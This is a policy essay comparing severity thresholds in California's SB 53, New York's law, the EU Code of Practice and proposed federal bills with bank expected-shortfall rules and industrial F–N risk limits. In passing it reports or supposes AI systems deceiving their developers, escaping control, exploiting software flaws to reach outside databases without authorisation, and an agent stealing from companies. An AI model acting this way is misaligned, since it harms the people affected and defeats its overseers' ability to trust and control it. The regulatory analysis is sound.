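The minimum level of harm in the legal definition determines which risks a company has to assess. In California and New York, a developer with a frontier model and more than $500 million in yearly revenue must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The framework must explain how the company sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities, what safeguards it applies and how it reviews them before releasing a model. The same framework requirements apply to an incident that seriously injures 51 people and one that kills 51 million, because both belong to the same legal class.

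The legal minimum is much lower than the one some companies chose for themselves, such as OpenAI's threshold of thousands of deaths, so it can bring smaller disasters into a company's risk assessments. Anthropic does not use the legal definition in its Responsible Scaling Policy and addresses SB 53 in separate compliance documents.

When a large developer releases a new frontier model, it must summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, the results and the role of any outside evaluators. It doesn't have to estimate how likely a disaster is or how many people could die. The California and New York laws both allow a company to use several tiers of thresholds, but neither requires it. Lawmakers in both states wrote that safety depends partly on developers taking care "proportional to the scale of the foreseeable risks", but this is a statement of intent, and a company can't be fined for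 ignoring it.

Incident reporting deadlines in California and New York depend on urgency, not on the number of people at risk. California allows 15 days after a developer discovers a critical safety incident. New York allows 72 hours after the developer determines, or has good reason to believe, that one has occurred, which makes it harder to delay a report by prolonging an investigation. Both states shorten the deadline to 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

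Some incidents are reportable well below the floor of 50 people. A single injury is enough if it results from someone stealing a model's weights or from a developer losing control of a model. But theft of the weights is not reportable if nobody has yet been hurt, even if the model could help design a pandemic pathogen. The July 2025 draft would have required a report of any unauthorised access to the weights. According to the committee's September 2025 analysis, also titled *SB 53*, lawmakers limited some types of incident to those that cause actual harm as one of several changes to meet opponents' concerns.

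That change means companies don't have to report minor breaches, but it also removes some of the best evidence about rare disasters. Recorded damage is a poor measure of how bad an incident could have become. The WannaCry worm, for example, could have done much more damage if a researcher had not accidentally triggered its off switch. Both laws still require a report, even without any harm, if a model deceives its developer outside a test in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

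Penalties don't grow with the damage either. The maximum fine for concealing a disaster is the same whether it cost $1 billion or $1 trillion. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million per violation, a limit that lawmakers cut from $10 million. New York can fine up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Both states base the amount on the severity of the violation, such as a failure to report an incident, not the severity of the incident itself.

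Victims may still be able to sue under other laws, and the damages could be much larger. But a company can't pay more than it has, so even the incentive from lawsuits stops growing for the largest disasters.

The New York law mentions the severity of incidents in one place. The office that receives incident reports may consider severity when deciding whether to pass them to other agencies.

### Damage spread over many incidents

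The July 2025 draft of SB 53 counted damage from "a single incident, scheme, or course of conduct". The final law counts only damage from a single incident and doesn't define the term. Suppose an AI agent, acting without human oversight, stole $2 million from each of 1,000 companies. The thefts would probably have counted as one scheme worth $2 billion under the earlier wording, but under the final wording a developer could argue that they were 1,000 incidents, each far below the law's minimum for damage. A worm that spread to the same companies from one release would more plausibly count as a single incident.

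How much harm the rule leaves out depends on how common very large losses are relative to smaller ones. The table shows how much of the expected damage falls below and above the $1 billion floor, assuming that losses from individual incidents range from $1 million to $1 trillion and follow a power law.

| Tail index α | Share from incidents below $1 billion | Share from incidents above $1 billion |
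|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 97% | 3% |
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 3% | 97% |

The law covers almost none of the expected damage when α is 1.5. It covers nearly all of it when α is 0.5, but puts incidents of $2 billion and $900 billion in the same class. Lowering the damage floor would increase coverage in the first case but barely change it in the second.

Scattered losses are easier to recover from than a single disaster, and laws against fraud and theft already apply to many of them. But those laws mostly deal with the person who committed the crime, so they give a developer little reason to measure how much its model has increased total losses.

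Small contributions from several developers can also disappear, because SB 53 asks only whether one developer's model will "materially contribute" to a disaster.

### Why lawmakers chose thresholds

SB 53 followed a broader bill, SB 1047, which would have required safeguards and outside audits, and banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024. He agreed that the state couldn't wait for a catastrophe before acting, but wanted rules based on evidence about how AI was developing. He then convened a group of experts, who recommended a policy of "trust but verify" in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025).

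To follow the most advanced systems without burdening smaller companies, lawmakers limited California's SB 53 to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations and reserved the heaviest duties for companies above a revenue threshold. The state's technology department must review these limits each year, considering whether developers can tell in advance if the law applies to them, how simple the test is, and whether outsiders can verify the answer.

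Those arguments are strong for thresholds based on computing power and revenue, because a company knows both figures, but weaker for a damage floor. Officials can count the victims after an incident, but a company assessing a new model has to judge how likely it is that more than 50 people will be hurt. The yearly review also doesn't cover the damage floor, so the department has no duty to recommend changing it as evidence about AI disasters accumulates.

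The computing threshold limits the act's burden, but it also exempts any model below it, even one that could help someone start a pandemic. Lawmakers acknowledged in the act that smaller companies' models may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future and might need further legislation.

Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* defends the law for relying on disclosure, because disclosure leaves developers room to experiment. A duty that grew with expected deaths would also be hard to enforce. Credible estimates for AI-assisted epidemics differ by more than a factor of a hundred, and a court would struggle to decide which one a company should have used.

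This is a good argument against fining a company for a wrong estimate, but not against requiring it to publish one. SB 53 already exempts a developer's good-faith statements about risk if they were reasonable at the time. A company that published a range for the probability and the death toll would therefore have some protection if the range proved wrong.

Even the existing duties are difficult to enforce. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) argues that California has no systematic way to check compliance and must rely on news reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. The advocacy group also argues in *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* that no existing law requires a developer's safety practices to be adequate to the risk. California can fine a large developer for breaking the framework the developer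 wrote, but the developer can rewrite that framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons for the change within 30 days.

### Risk tiers in the European Union

According to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a consensus is emerging on regulating frontier models through published safety frameworks. In these frameworks, the EU asks for more information about severity than California does. The EU's AI Act defines systemic risk by broad effects on the EU market, public health, safety, fundamental rights or society, with no minimum number of deaths or financial loss. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives companies a voluntary way to meet the act's requirements.

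Companies that sign the Code's safety chapter must assess at least four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. For each risk, they define measurable "systemic risk tiers" based on a model's capabilities, and may also use its tendencies or estimates of risk. At least one tier must be above the level the model has reached, but the company decides how far above.

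The company must then explain how it uses the tiers to decide whether each risk, and the overall risk, is acceptable. These acceptance criteria must include a safety margin for uncertainty, such as the chance that a test has understated what the model can do. If the risk is not acceptable, the company must take appropriate measures before going ahead. SB 53 has no comparable rule for a model whose capabilities are uncertain.

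The Code also requires companies to estimate the probability and severity of harm. They can do this with a probability distribution or a range of damage in euros, but ratings such as "unlikely" and "high impact" are also enough. These ratings have the same weakness as Anthropic's "low" and "very low". The Code doesn't set a numerical limit on acceptable risk, so two companies can follow it while accepting very different amounts of expected harm.

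Deadlines for reporting serious incidents vary with the type of harm. Companies have 2 days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death and 15 for other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. A breach can be reportable even if nobody is hurt, but the 10-day limit for deaths does not depend on how many people die.

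Fines under the AI Act can reach 3% of a developer's worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with €10 billion in turnover, the maximum is €300 million. That is a much stronger incentive than California's maximum of $1 million, though the EU maximum rises with the company's turnover rather than with the damage caused.

### The first year of SB 53

In November 2026, the Carnegie Endowment published a study of how California should implement SB 53. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) reports that some risks that were hypothetical when the law passed are now documented concerns. Models have found and exploited unknown software flaws and gained unauthorised access to outside databases. A developer might not have to report such an incident unless it injured someone, caused damage above the law's floor or involved the kind of deception the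 law describes.

Singer and colleagues see the law mainly as a way to produce evidence for later policy. They want California to make sure that developers report enough about serious incidents, to strengthen outside evaluation and to prepare for AI that fully automates AI research. They also note that New York and Illinois have followed California's approach, so a gap in California's reporting rules could affect other states. (Several contributors have since moved to organisations with a stake in the subject, including Anthropic, OpenAI and the California office that receives the reports.)

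The first public summary of incidents, due in January 2027, will combine reports and remove names. Singer and colleagues say that how officials sort incident reports is one of the early choices that will shape how the state manages risk. Officials could prioritize incidents with the worst possible outcomes, as well as those that have already done the most damage. A brief loss of control over a model with access to a power grid might then get more attention than a completed theft of $2 million. This would let the state account for severity in its response without changing the legal definition.

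### Federal proposals

According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), three serious bills on frontier AI were before the US Congress in December 2026. The SAFE AI Act, the MONITOR Act and a revised FRONTIER Act would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department, establish evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. The MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Approval would still be a yes-or-no decision, although a regulator could demand stronger evidence where the possible damage was greater.

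The July 2026 text of the U.S. House's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) came closer to a severity-weighted rule. It kept California's threshold of 50 people or $1 billion and the single-incident rule, but added help with cyber weapons to the list of conduct. It also made theft of a model's weights and loss of control reportable even if nobody was hurt.

For the largest developers, licensed outside organisations would judge whether safeguards were good enough for a model's benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. They would have to consider the "probability and magnitude" of both. They could therefore judge two models differently if both had the same benefits and the same chance of causing a disaster above the harm threshold, but one model's disasters would be far larger, whereas SB 53 treats the two risks alike.

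This test would depend on estimates of severity that are hard to check. The July text would let the government revoke an organisation's licence if models it had approved turned out to have inadequate safeguards. But if an organisation put the yearly chance of disaster at 0.1% when it was really 1%, there would still be a 95% chance of five years without a disaster. The test also has no absolute limit, so it could allow a substantial chance of an enormous loss if the model were profitable enough. Hashim and colleagues call the revised bill the least prescriptive of the three.

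*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), a policy proposal with no named author, would grade hazards on a scale of levels. Government scientists and the defence, intelligence and health agencies would define the levels and the safeguards each one requires. The scale would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control, and the government would test it against real incidents and publish it within six months. Federal examiners working inside the companies would check that the safeguards matched each model's risk. Companies would no longer choose their own thresholds, so they would find it harder to rewrite one as a model approached it.

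The proposal doesn't specify whether a level would depend on a model's abilities, the probability of harm or the possible damage. It draws on two existing systems. The Energy Department's categories for nuclear facilities are based on damage, specifically whether the effects of an accident would stay local, spread across the site or reach beyond it. The US biosafety levels also inspired Anthropic's first policy, which turned them into steps in ability. To avoid basing levels on ability, the agencies could assign each level a range of deaths or financial losses, and keep adding levels above the lowest one that counts as catastrophic.

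## How bank regulators replaced value at risk with expected shortfall

Lawmakers who want AI rules to take severity into account can learn from bank regulation. Banks must hold capital, money from shareholders that can absorb losses. International standards dating from 1996 let banks use a measure called value at risk to work out how much capital their trading required. This measure ignored the severity of the worst losses, and regulators have spent more than a decade replacing it with expected shortfall, which depends on how large those losses are.

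### The two formulas

Value at risk is the loss that a bank will exceed only with a small, set probability. A bank with a one-day value at risk of $10 million at the 99% level should lose more than $10 million on about one trading day in a hundred. Expected shortfall is the average loss in the cases beyond that point. At a level p, such as 99%, the formulas are:

Value at risk(p) = the smallest x for which the probability of losing x or less is at least p.

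Expected shortfall(p) = 1/(1 − p) × ∫ Value at risk(u) du, with the integral running from p to 1.

The second formula averages value at risk over every level above p, so it includes the largest losses. Taleb and colleagues noted that value at risk corresponds to the threshold K in their dispute with Tetlock, and that expected shortfall corresponds to the harm beyond K. Under a power law, expected shortfall is therefore α/(α − 1) times value at risk, the same multiplier as before.

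The four invented AI systems each have a 1% yearly chance of killing more than 1,000 people. Nothing happens in the other 99% of years, so all four have a value at risk of zero at the 97.5% level. But their expected shortfalls at that level are 600 deaths when α is 3, 1,200 when it is 1.5, about 6,400 when it is 1 and 1.1 million when it is 0.5.

### Two loans that look safe separately

In a standard example, two loans each have a 4% chance of losing 100. At the 95% level, each has a value at risk of 0, because the chance of losing nothing is 96%. If the loans are independent, the chance that neither fails is 92.16%, so their combined value at risk is 100. A bank that holds both loans therefore needs some capital, even though each loan alone appears to need none.

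For one loan, the worst 5% of cases consists of the 4% in which it fails and the loss is 100, plus another 1% with no loss, so the expected shortfall is 4% × 100 / 5%, or 80. For the two independent loans, the worst 5% consists of the 0.16% of cases in which both fail and the loss is 200, plus another 4.84% in which one fails and the loss is 100. The expected shortfall is therefore 103.2, which is less than the sum of 160 for the separate loans.

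| Portfolio | Value at risk (95%) | Expected shortfall (95%) |
|---|---|---|
| One loan | 0 | 80 |
| Two independent loans | 100 | 103.2 |
| Two loans that always fail together | 0 | 160 |

In the last and most worrying row, the loans always fail together. The chance of any loss falls back to 4% and value at risk returns to zero, although a failure now loses 200. Expected shortfall rises to 160. The expected shortfall of the combined loans can never exceed the sum of their separate figures, which makes it what statisticians call a coherent measure of risk. *What is the best risk measure in practice* (2013) compares the standard measures and explains that value at risk is not coherent and ignores the severity of losses beyond it.

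AI models can also pass a test individually but exceed its limit together. If a regulator accepts any yearly chance of catastrophe below 5%, two independent models with a 4% chance each would pass, although the chance of at least one catastrophe is 7.84%. If a shared flaw meant the two models only ever failed together, that chance would be 4%, and the pair would look as safe as a single model. With expected shortfall, the regulator could set a limit for the whole industry and divide it among developers. If each developer stayed within its share, the total would stay within the limit, even if all their models failed together.

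The parallel with loans has limits. A bank knows which loans it holds and can calculate their combined risk, but nobody has equivalent information about every company's AI models. Adding up the models' separate risks could also count the same attack twice, because an attacker who already has one capable model may gain little from a second.

A bank also benefits from pooling independent loans because the same capital can cover whichever one fails. A reserve of money can't undo deaths, and two independent models cause the same expected number of deaths whether they belong to one company or two. Expected shortfall could help a regulator decide how strong safeguards should be, but it wouldn't absorb losses as a bank's capital does.

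### Why the Basel Committee changed the measure

The Basel Committee, a group of central banks and supervisors, sets international standards for bank capital. Its July 2009 *Revisions to the Basel II market risk framework* said the 1996 rules had missed some key risks behind the trading losses that began in mid-2007. The revisions added capital charges but kept value at risk.

The Basel Committee's *Fundamental review of the trading book* (2013) said that value at risk couldn't capture tail risk and had encouraged banks to take more of it. For example, a trader might earn $1 million for insuring someone against an event with a 0.5% chance of happening, and lose $1 billion if it did. The trade loses about $4 million on average, but value at risk at the 99% level shows no loss. The trade's expected shortfall at the 97.5% level is about $200 million.

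Besides the flaw in value at risk itself, banks' estimates had two other problems. They were based on calm markets, and they assumed that banks could sell or hedge everything within ten days. The Committee therefore required estimates based on a period of severe stress, and longer time horizons for assets that are hard to sell. Because it made these changes together with the switch to expected shortfall, it would be hard to tell how much the switch had contributed, even if banks became much safer.

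The Committee replaced value at risk at 99% with expected shortfall at 97.5%, expecting the new measure to capture a broadly similar level of risk. If losses follow a bell curve, the two are almost equal, at 2.33 and 2.34 standard deviations above the average loss. If losses follow a power law, expected shortfall at 97.5% is about 1.1 times value at risk at 99% when α is 3, 1.6 times when α is 1.5 and 4.8 times when α is 1.1. The new measure therefore requires little extra capital unless a bank's losses have a heavy tail.

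### Fifteen years from proposal to practice

The Committee first proposed the change in May 2012 and adopted it in January 2016. It revised the rules in 2019 and set a start date of January 2022, then delayed the start by a year because of COVID-19. Canada and Japan have implemented the rules, but other jurisdictions have waited to see what their competitors would do.

The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) …/... amending Regulation (EU) No 575/2013* (2026) confirms that the rules will apply in the EU from January 2027, after two postponements. For the first three years, a multiplier will offset any resulting increase in a bank's capital requirement. The United Kingdom plans to start with a standardised method in 2027 and allow banks' own models under the new rules in 2028. The United States published a new proposal in March 2026, and the Federal Reserve was due to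 vote on final rules on 10 December, according to *The Fed Votes Thursday on Bank Capital* (Gayed, 2026).

Few banks calculate expected shortfall with their own models. Most use the standardised method, applying risk weights that regulators set using expected shortfall. Bank of Montreal and UBS, which already follow the new rules, both chose this method (Wood, 2026, *Already under FRTB, some banks hope for modelling reprieve*). Risk managers expect planned reforms to increase the use of banks' own models only slightly (Wilkes, 2026, *FRTB revamp won’t restore models to past glory, risk managers say*).

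### Why expected shortfall can't be scored alone

One drawback of the change is that forecasts of expected shortfall are harder to check. Statisticians call a measure elicitable if some scoring rule rewards forecasters for reporting its true value, as the Brier score does for a probability. Value at risk is elicitable. At the 95% level, for example, a suitable rule gives a penalty of 0.95 for each dollar by which the loss exceeds the forecast and 0.05 for each dollar by which the loss is below it.

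The statistician Tilmann Gneiting proved in 2011 that expected shortfall is not elicitable. Two investments help show why. Investment A always loses 80, and investment B is the single loan, with a 4% chance of losing 100. Both have an expected shortfall of 80 at the 95% level, so a scoring rule that elicited expected shortfall would have to make 80 the best forecast for each.

Suppose a coin toss decides which investment the bank gets. The expected score of any forecast is then the average of its expected scores for A and B, so 80, the best forecast for each, is also the best for the coin toss. But the coin toss gives a 2% chance of losing 100 and a 50% chance of losing 80, so the average loss in the worst 5% of cases is (2% × 100 + 3% × 80) / 5%, or 88. Any rule that gives the correct forecast the best expected score for both A and B therefore fails to do so for the coin toss, so no suitable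 rule can exist.

Forecasters can get around this problem by reporting both value at risk and expected shortfall, as *Expected Shortfall is jointly elicitable with Value at Risk* (Fissler, Ziegel and Gneiting, 2015) explains. Fissler and Ziegel had proved that a scoring rule exists for the pair. Investment A has a value at risk of 80 and investment B has one of 0, so their correct pairs differ and the contradiction disappears. Once value at risk is known, expected shortfall is the average of the losses beyond it, and averages can be scored.

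The joint rule lets a supervisor test whether one model forecasts better than another. But *Elicitability and its Application in Risk Management* (2017) cautions that the rule can only compare forecasts of value at risk and expected shortfall as a pair. A bank could therefore score poorly because of its value at risk forecast, even if its expected shortfall forecast was accurate.

Supervisors can still test expected shortfall in other ways. *Multinomial VaR Backtests* (2016) proposes counting how often losses exceed value at risk at several levels, because the average value at risk across those levels approximates expected shortfall. The approximation is worse for heavy tails. With four evenly spaced levels starting at 97.5%, the average is 94% of the true expected shortfall for a bell curve, but only 53% for a power law with an α of 1.5. Most of the gap comes from beyond the highest level,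 where there are the fewest losses to count.

### Back-testing still counts breaches

Back-testing compares a model's past forecasts with what happened. Under the current international rules, set out in the Basel Committee's *Calculation of RWA for market risk*, banks calculate capital with expected shortfall but back-test their models with value at risk. A breach occurs when a day's loss exceeds the one-day value at risk at the 99% level. An accurate model should produce about two or three breaches in 250 trading days.

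The Committee rejected a single pass mark for this test. If supervisors failed every model with five or more breaches, they would fail 10.8% of accurate models and pass 12.8% of models whose true breach rate was 3% instead of 1%. Raising the cut-off to seven breaches would fail only 1.4% of accurate models but pass 37.5% of models with the 3% rate.

The Committee instead created three zones. With up to four breaches, the multiplier on the bank's capital requirement is 1.50, and there is normally no penalty. With five to nine, the multiplier rises from 1.70 to 1.92. With ten or more, it is 2.00, and the supervisor may stop the bank from using the model. AI developers could use a similar scale for uncertain test results, strengthening safeguards as evidence of a dangerous ability accumulates.

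The zones don't depend on the size of the losses. If a bank's value at risk is $10 million, losses of $11 million, $12 million and $13 million put it in the lowest zone, and so do losses of $11 million, $12 million and $900 million. The bank must document and explain every breach, so its supervisor would presumably notice the $900 million loss, but the formula would not add a penalty.

Estimating expected shortfall also takes more information about extreme losses. In a year with 250 observations, the worst 2.5% is about six observations. If those losses are $60 million, $40 million, $30 million, $25 million, $23 million and $20 million, expected shortfall is their average, $33 million. If the largest loss were $600 million, the average would be $123 million, while value at risk at the 99% level would stay at $30 million. Expected shortfall is useful because it reflects such a loss, but a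 single observation can then determine most of the estimate. If no such loss occurred in the chosen year, the bank has to rely on assumptions about the tail.

Some researchers doubted that expected shortfall would capture extreme events any better than value at risk, according to a summary by the CFA Institute (2013). It reflects extremes that value at risk ignores, but only if they appear in the data.

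Regulators also kept value at risk for the danger that a company or government whose securities a bank trades will default. Banks measure this over one year at the 99.9% level, so the weakness in the two-loan example remains. A bond with a 0.03% yearly chance of default, the lowest the rules let a bank assume, has a value at risk of zero. Four such bonds from independent issuers have about a 0.12% chance of at least one default, so their combined value at risk is the full loss on one bond.

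### Catastrophes with almost no observations

AI regulators would have far less evidence than bank supervisors. Collecting 250 results for a forecast of yearly losses would take 250 years. At the 97.5% level, only about one year in 40 would have a loss beyond value at risk, and the models and defences would change long before anyone had six such years to average. A joint scoring rule would help little, because it also needs observed losses.

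Banks must base expected shortfall on the most severe 12 months for their current portfolio, searching at least as far back as 2007. AI has no comparable year, but developers could use COVID-19 or the NotPetya cyberattack as stress scenarios. They would have to justify their estimates of how likely AI is to cause something similar and how much worse it could get.

The Basel rules have a procedure for market risks with too little price data. A bank must propose a stress scenario at least as cautious as its expected shortfall estimate for other risks. If the supervisor accepts none of the bank's scenarios, the bank must assume the maximum possible loss. An AI regulator could similarly require developers to defend a severe scenario for each danger. But assuming the maximum possible loss from an engineered epidemic would justify almost any restriction, because that loss is close to the whole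 human population. The regulator would have to choose a smaller figure, and that choice might determine the result.

A very cautious default can also discourage companies from estimating risk themselves. The European Commission found that risks with too little data were a major obstacle to banks using their own models and were adding more to capital requirements than expected. The Commission is temporarily reducing the number of price observations that banks need before they can model a risk.

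Supervisors could still test developers' forecasts of less severe events that happen more often. A company might forecast how many times its agents will gain unauthorised access to outside systems in the next three months, and the average cost of the worst tenth of those incidents. If it also forecast the cost that separates the worst tenth from the rest, a supervisor could score the two cost forecasts together. Good scores would be evidence that the company understood ordinary failures, but much weaker evidence that it understood a catastrophe that happened in a different way, such as an epidemic.

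For catastrophes, the standardised method may be a better template than banks' own calculations. A regulator could publish a range of death tolls for each danger, and developers would estimate how much their models changed the chance of an attack. Every company would then use the same assumptions about severity, so none could lower its estimated risk by assuming that extreme death tolls were less likely. But if the regulator's range were too low, every company's estimate would be too.

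## Limits on frequency and deaths in industrial safety, and the proposal to use them for AI

If AI regulators published a standard death toll for each danger, as bank regulators publish risk weights, they would still have to decide how often each toll was acceptable. Regulators of chemical plants, dams and nuclear reactors already set such limits, and the more people an accident would kill, the less often they permit it. Some researchers want similar limits for AI.

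### Frequency and deaths on one chart

An F–N curve plots F, the yearly frequency of accidents that kill N or more people, against N. For rare accidents, F is almost the same as the yearly exceedance probability. Both axes usually have logarithmic scales, on which a power law is a straight line.

Regulators draw a limit line on the same chart, and a site fails if its curve rises above the line at any point. TU Delft's *Safety Standards*, a chapter of a university textbook, gives the usual formula for the line:

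F ≤ C / N^α.

C sets the height of the line, and α sets its steepness. If a site's accidents followed the line exactly, their death tolls would have a power-law tail with tail index α.

Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulates industrial safety, published a single point instead of a whole line. HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001) treats the risk of an accident that kills 50 or more people as intolerable if its estimated frequency is more than one in 5,000 a year. The figure comes from a study of industrial sites at Canvey Island on the Thames. Parliament discussed the risk to people living nearby, and ministers judged it just tolerable after improvements.

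Drawing a line from this point requires choosing a slope. HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, since withdrawn, assumed an α of 1, so an accident with ten times as many deaths had to be ten times as rare. Koessler and colleagues report that the Dutch nuclear limit falls with the square of N. It allows accidents with ten or more deaths once in 100,000 years, and each tenfold increase in deaths makes the permitted frequency a hundred times lower.

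| Deaths in one accident | British point, extended with α = 1 | Dutch nuclear limit (α = 2) |
|---|---|---|
| 50 or more | Once in 5,000 years | Once in 2.5 million years |
| 1,000 or more | Once in 100,000 years | Once in 1 billion years |
| 1 million or more | Once in 100 million years | Once in 1,000 trillion years |

The usual reason for the steeper line is that people may consider 1,000 deaths in one explosion worse than 1,000 deaths in separate traffic accidents. TU Delft's chapter calls a line with an α of 2 "risk averse" and one with an α of 1 "risk neutral".

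### How many deaths a 1/N line permits

With an α of 1, the British point gives a limit of 0.01/N. Multiplying the permitted frequency by the number of deaths gives 0.01 deaths a year everywhere on the line. Høj's *F-N Criterion lines* explains that a single type of accident therefore carries the same risk wherever it falls on the line.

A site with many types of accident can have a much higher total. If its curve followed the line from 50 deaths to 8 billion, the formula for expected harm above a threshold would give:

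0.01 + 0.01 × ln(8 billion / 50) ≈ 0.2 expected deaths a year.

Each tenfold band of severity adds about 0.023 expected deaths a year, so accidents that kill between 100 million and 1 billion people contribute as much as those that kill between 100 and 1,000. The Dutch limit permits only about 0.00004 expected deaths a year from accidents that kill at least 50 people, and about nine-tenths of that total comes from accidents that kill fewer than 500.

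HSE never proposed extending its criterion to 8 billion deaths. It warned that the criterion applied directly only to major industrial installations and might not suit burst dams or crowd crushes. If the largest possible accident at a chemical site killed 10,000 people, the line would permit about 0.06 expected deaths a year. The other two-thirds of the 0.2 comes from larger death tolls, which such a site could not cause.

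### The objection from Evans and Verlander

Evans and Verlander argued in *What Is Wrong with Criterion FN-Lines for Judging the Tolerability of Risk?* (1997) that limit lines can lead to unreasonable and inconsistent decisions. Whether a site passes depends only on the point where its curve is highest relative to the line.

For example, a plant whose only possible accident kills 50 people once in 4,000 years would have 0.0125 expected deaths a year and fail the British criterion. A second plant whose accident frequencies stayed just under the extended line at every size up to 10,000 deaths would pass, although it would have about five times as many expected deaths.

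The inconsistency appears when a regulator combines two sites. Evans and Høj (2023), in *FN-criterion lines, criticism by Evans and Verlander*, give an example with a limit of 1/N for each site. One site has an accident that kills 10 people every 10 years and the other has one that kills 100 people every 100 years, so each site is exactly at its limit.

If a regulator assesses the two sites together, their combined limit is 2/N. Accidents that kill at least 10 people happen 0.11 times a year across both sites and the limit is 0.2, so the pair is at 55% of its limit, although neither site has changed and the expected number of deaths is still two a year. If both accidents were one and a half times as frequent, each site would fail its own limit, but together they would pass at 83% of the combined limit. An AI developer could similarly fail separate limits for cyberattacks and epidemics but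 pass a combined one.

Evans and Verlander would instead minimise expected disutility. A regulator would score how bad each accident is (its disutility), multiply the score by the accident's frequency and add up the results. The total for two sites is the sum of their separate totals, so combining sites can't change the verdict. The score can also rise faster than the number of deaths. If the score were the number of deaths to the power 1.5, an accident that killed 100 people would count as much as about 32 accidents that killed 10 each.

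This rule is better in principle, but it requires estimating the whole tail. With that score and a tail index of 1, each tenfold band of severity would add about three times as much disutility as the band below it, so the result would depend mostly on the largest and least certain events. A limit line at least lets a regulator examine one death toll at a time and identify which one is the problem.

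For a 1/N line, the two approaches also can't disagree by much. Any site whose curve touches the extended British line without crossing it has between 0.01 and 0.2 expected deaths a year from accidents that kill at least 50 people. Expected deaths at such sites can therefore differ by at most a factor of 20, whereas those for the four invented AI systems differed by a factor of almost 2,000.

HSE conceded that the F–N method had drawbacks, but considered it "a helpful tool if used sensibly" when little else was available. The method also lets regulators compare industrial accidents with natural disasters. HSE later moved towards Evans and Verlander's position in its guidance for chemical sites. After research questioned giving large accidents extra mathematical weight, it told inspectors to prefer expected deaths when judging whether a company had done enough. F–N charts remain common elsewhere.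 According to *Tolerability of societal risk criteria*, they are the most widely used criteria among authorities that explicitly consider risk in dam safety decisions.

### The case for risk thresholds in AI

Koessler and colleagues proposed in 2024 that AI developers and regulators adopt risk thresholds, which could take the form of a limit line. They think risk thresholds are more principled than capability thresholds because a risk threshold limits the harm itself. A company that commits to a limit in advance also has less room to decide afterwards that whatever risk it found was acceptable. A limit on harm lets the company find cheaper or better safeguards, whereas a rule that requires particular safeguards may become outdated.

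Koessler and colleagues would use risk thresholds mainly to help set capability thresholds, because estimates of AI risk are unreliable. A company that exceeded a risk threshold could still be required, for example, to notify its board or a regulator, or to run more tests.

Many industries use two risk thresholds. Above the higher one, the risk is unacceptable. Between the two, companies must make the risk "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), which means adding safeguards until the cost would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. HSE's guidance for chemical sites valued preventing one death at about £1.65 million in 2008. It mentioned a suggestion that companies close to the higher threshold should spend up to ten times the benefit, or £16.5 million per death prevented. Between the two thresholds, companies must therefore spend more on a safeguard if it would prevent more deaths.

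### From a risk limit to a capability threshold

Suppose a regulator wants to derive a capability threshold from a risk limit, and the limit is that one company's model may add at most 100 expected deaths a year from epidemics. If an epidemic kills 2.5 million people on average, as in Righetti's estimate, the model may add at most 0.004 percentage points to the yearly chance of an epidemic (100 / 2.5 million).

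Next, the regulator needs a model of the attack. Suppose one of the AI's users attempts such an attack every 20 years on average, and one in ten attackers who can make the virus goes on to cause an epidemic. Each percentage point the AI adds to an attacker's chance of making the virus then adds 0.005 percentage points to the yearly chance of an epidemic (5% × 1% × 10%). The capability threshold is therefore an uplift of 0.8 percentage points.

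Safeguards that stop 95% of these attackers from getting help would leave 5% of the added risk, so the model could provide 16 percentage points of uplift before exceeding the same limit. The limit therefore sets two capability thresholds: at 0.8 points the company needs these safeguards, and at 16 points it needs stronger ones or must withhold the model.

The lower threshold would be almost impossible to test directly. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in success from 6% to 6.8%, a trial would need about 15,000 people in each group. Detecting a rise from 6% to 22% would take only about 70 people in each group, slightly fewer than in the trial with 153 novices. A company could therefore test for the upper threshold, but would have to rely on indirect evidence or a wide safety margin for the lower one. It would also need good evidence of how well the safeguards work, because if they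 stopped 90% of attackers instead of 95%, the upper threshold would fall from 16 percentage points to 8.

Both thresholds depend on severity. If the average epidemic killed 10 million people, they would fall to 0.2 and 4 points. A change in the estimated death toll changes the threshold by a known amount, which is the main advantage over choosing a capability threshold by judging that some level of help is "meaningful".

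The limit of 100 deaths is arbitrary, and it is 500 times the 0.2 deaths a year that the extended British line permits. With a limit of 0.2, safeguards would be required at an uplift of 0.0016 percentage points, or 16 extra successes per million attempts. A regulator that copied the limit for a chemical site would in effect require safeguards on any model that gave attackers even slight help.

The effect of a limit also depends on whether it covers one danger or several. US regulators once had separate limits of 30 in a million for each of three dangers from a rocket launch: debris, toxic gas and blast. They replaced these with a combined limit of 100 in a million, which kept the total about the same. An AI regulator would likewise have to divide a total among dangers, and also among companies.

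### Proposals since 2024

In February 2025, the Frontier Model Forum described another compromise, which Meta had already adopted. A company specifies the outcomes it considers intolerable and the scenarios that could lead to them, then tests whether its model would uniquely enable one of those scenarios. This approach focuses on harm but can still give a yes-or-no answer.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (June 2025) reported that companies use different baselines when they judge residual risk. Some measure the risk a model adds beyond that of tools already available. The Forum warns that this can lead to "risk creep", in which each new model adds a little risk and raises the baseline for the next. If ten successive models each raised the chance of an attack by 10%, the chance would end up about 2.6 times as high. A fixed baseline avoids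 this, but a company that uses one may fall behind less careful competitors.

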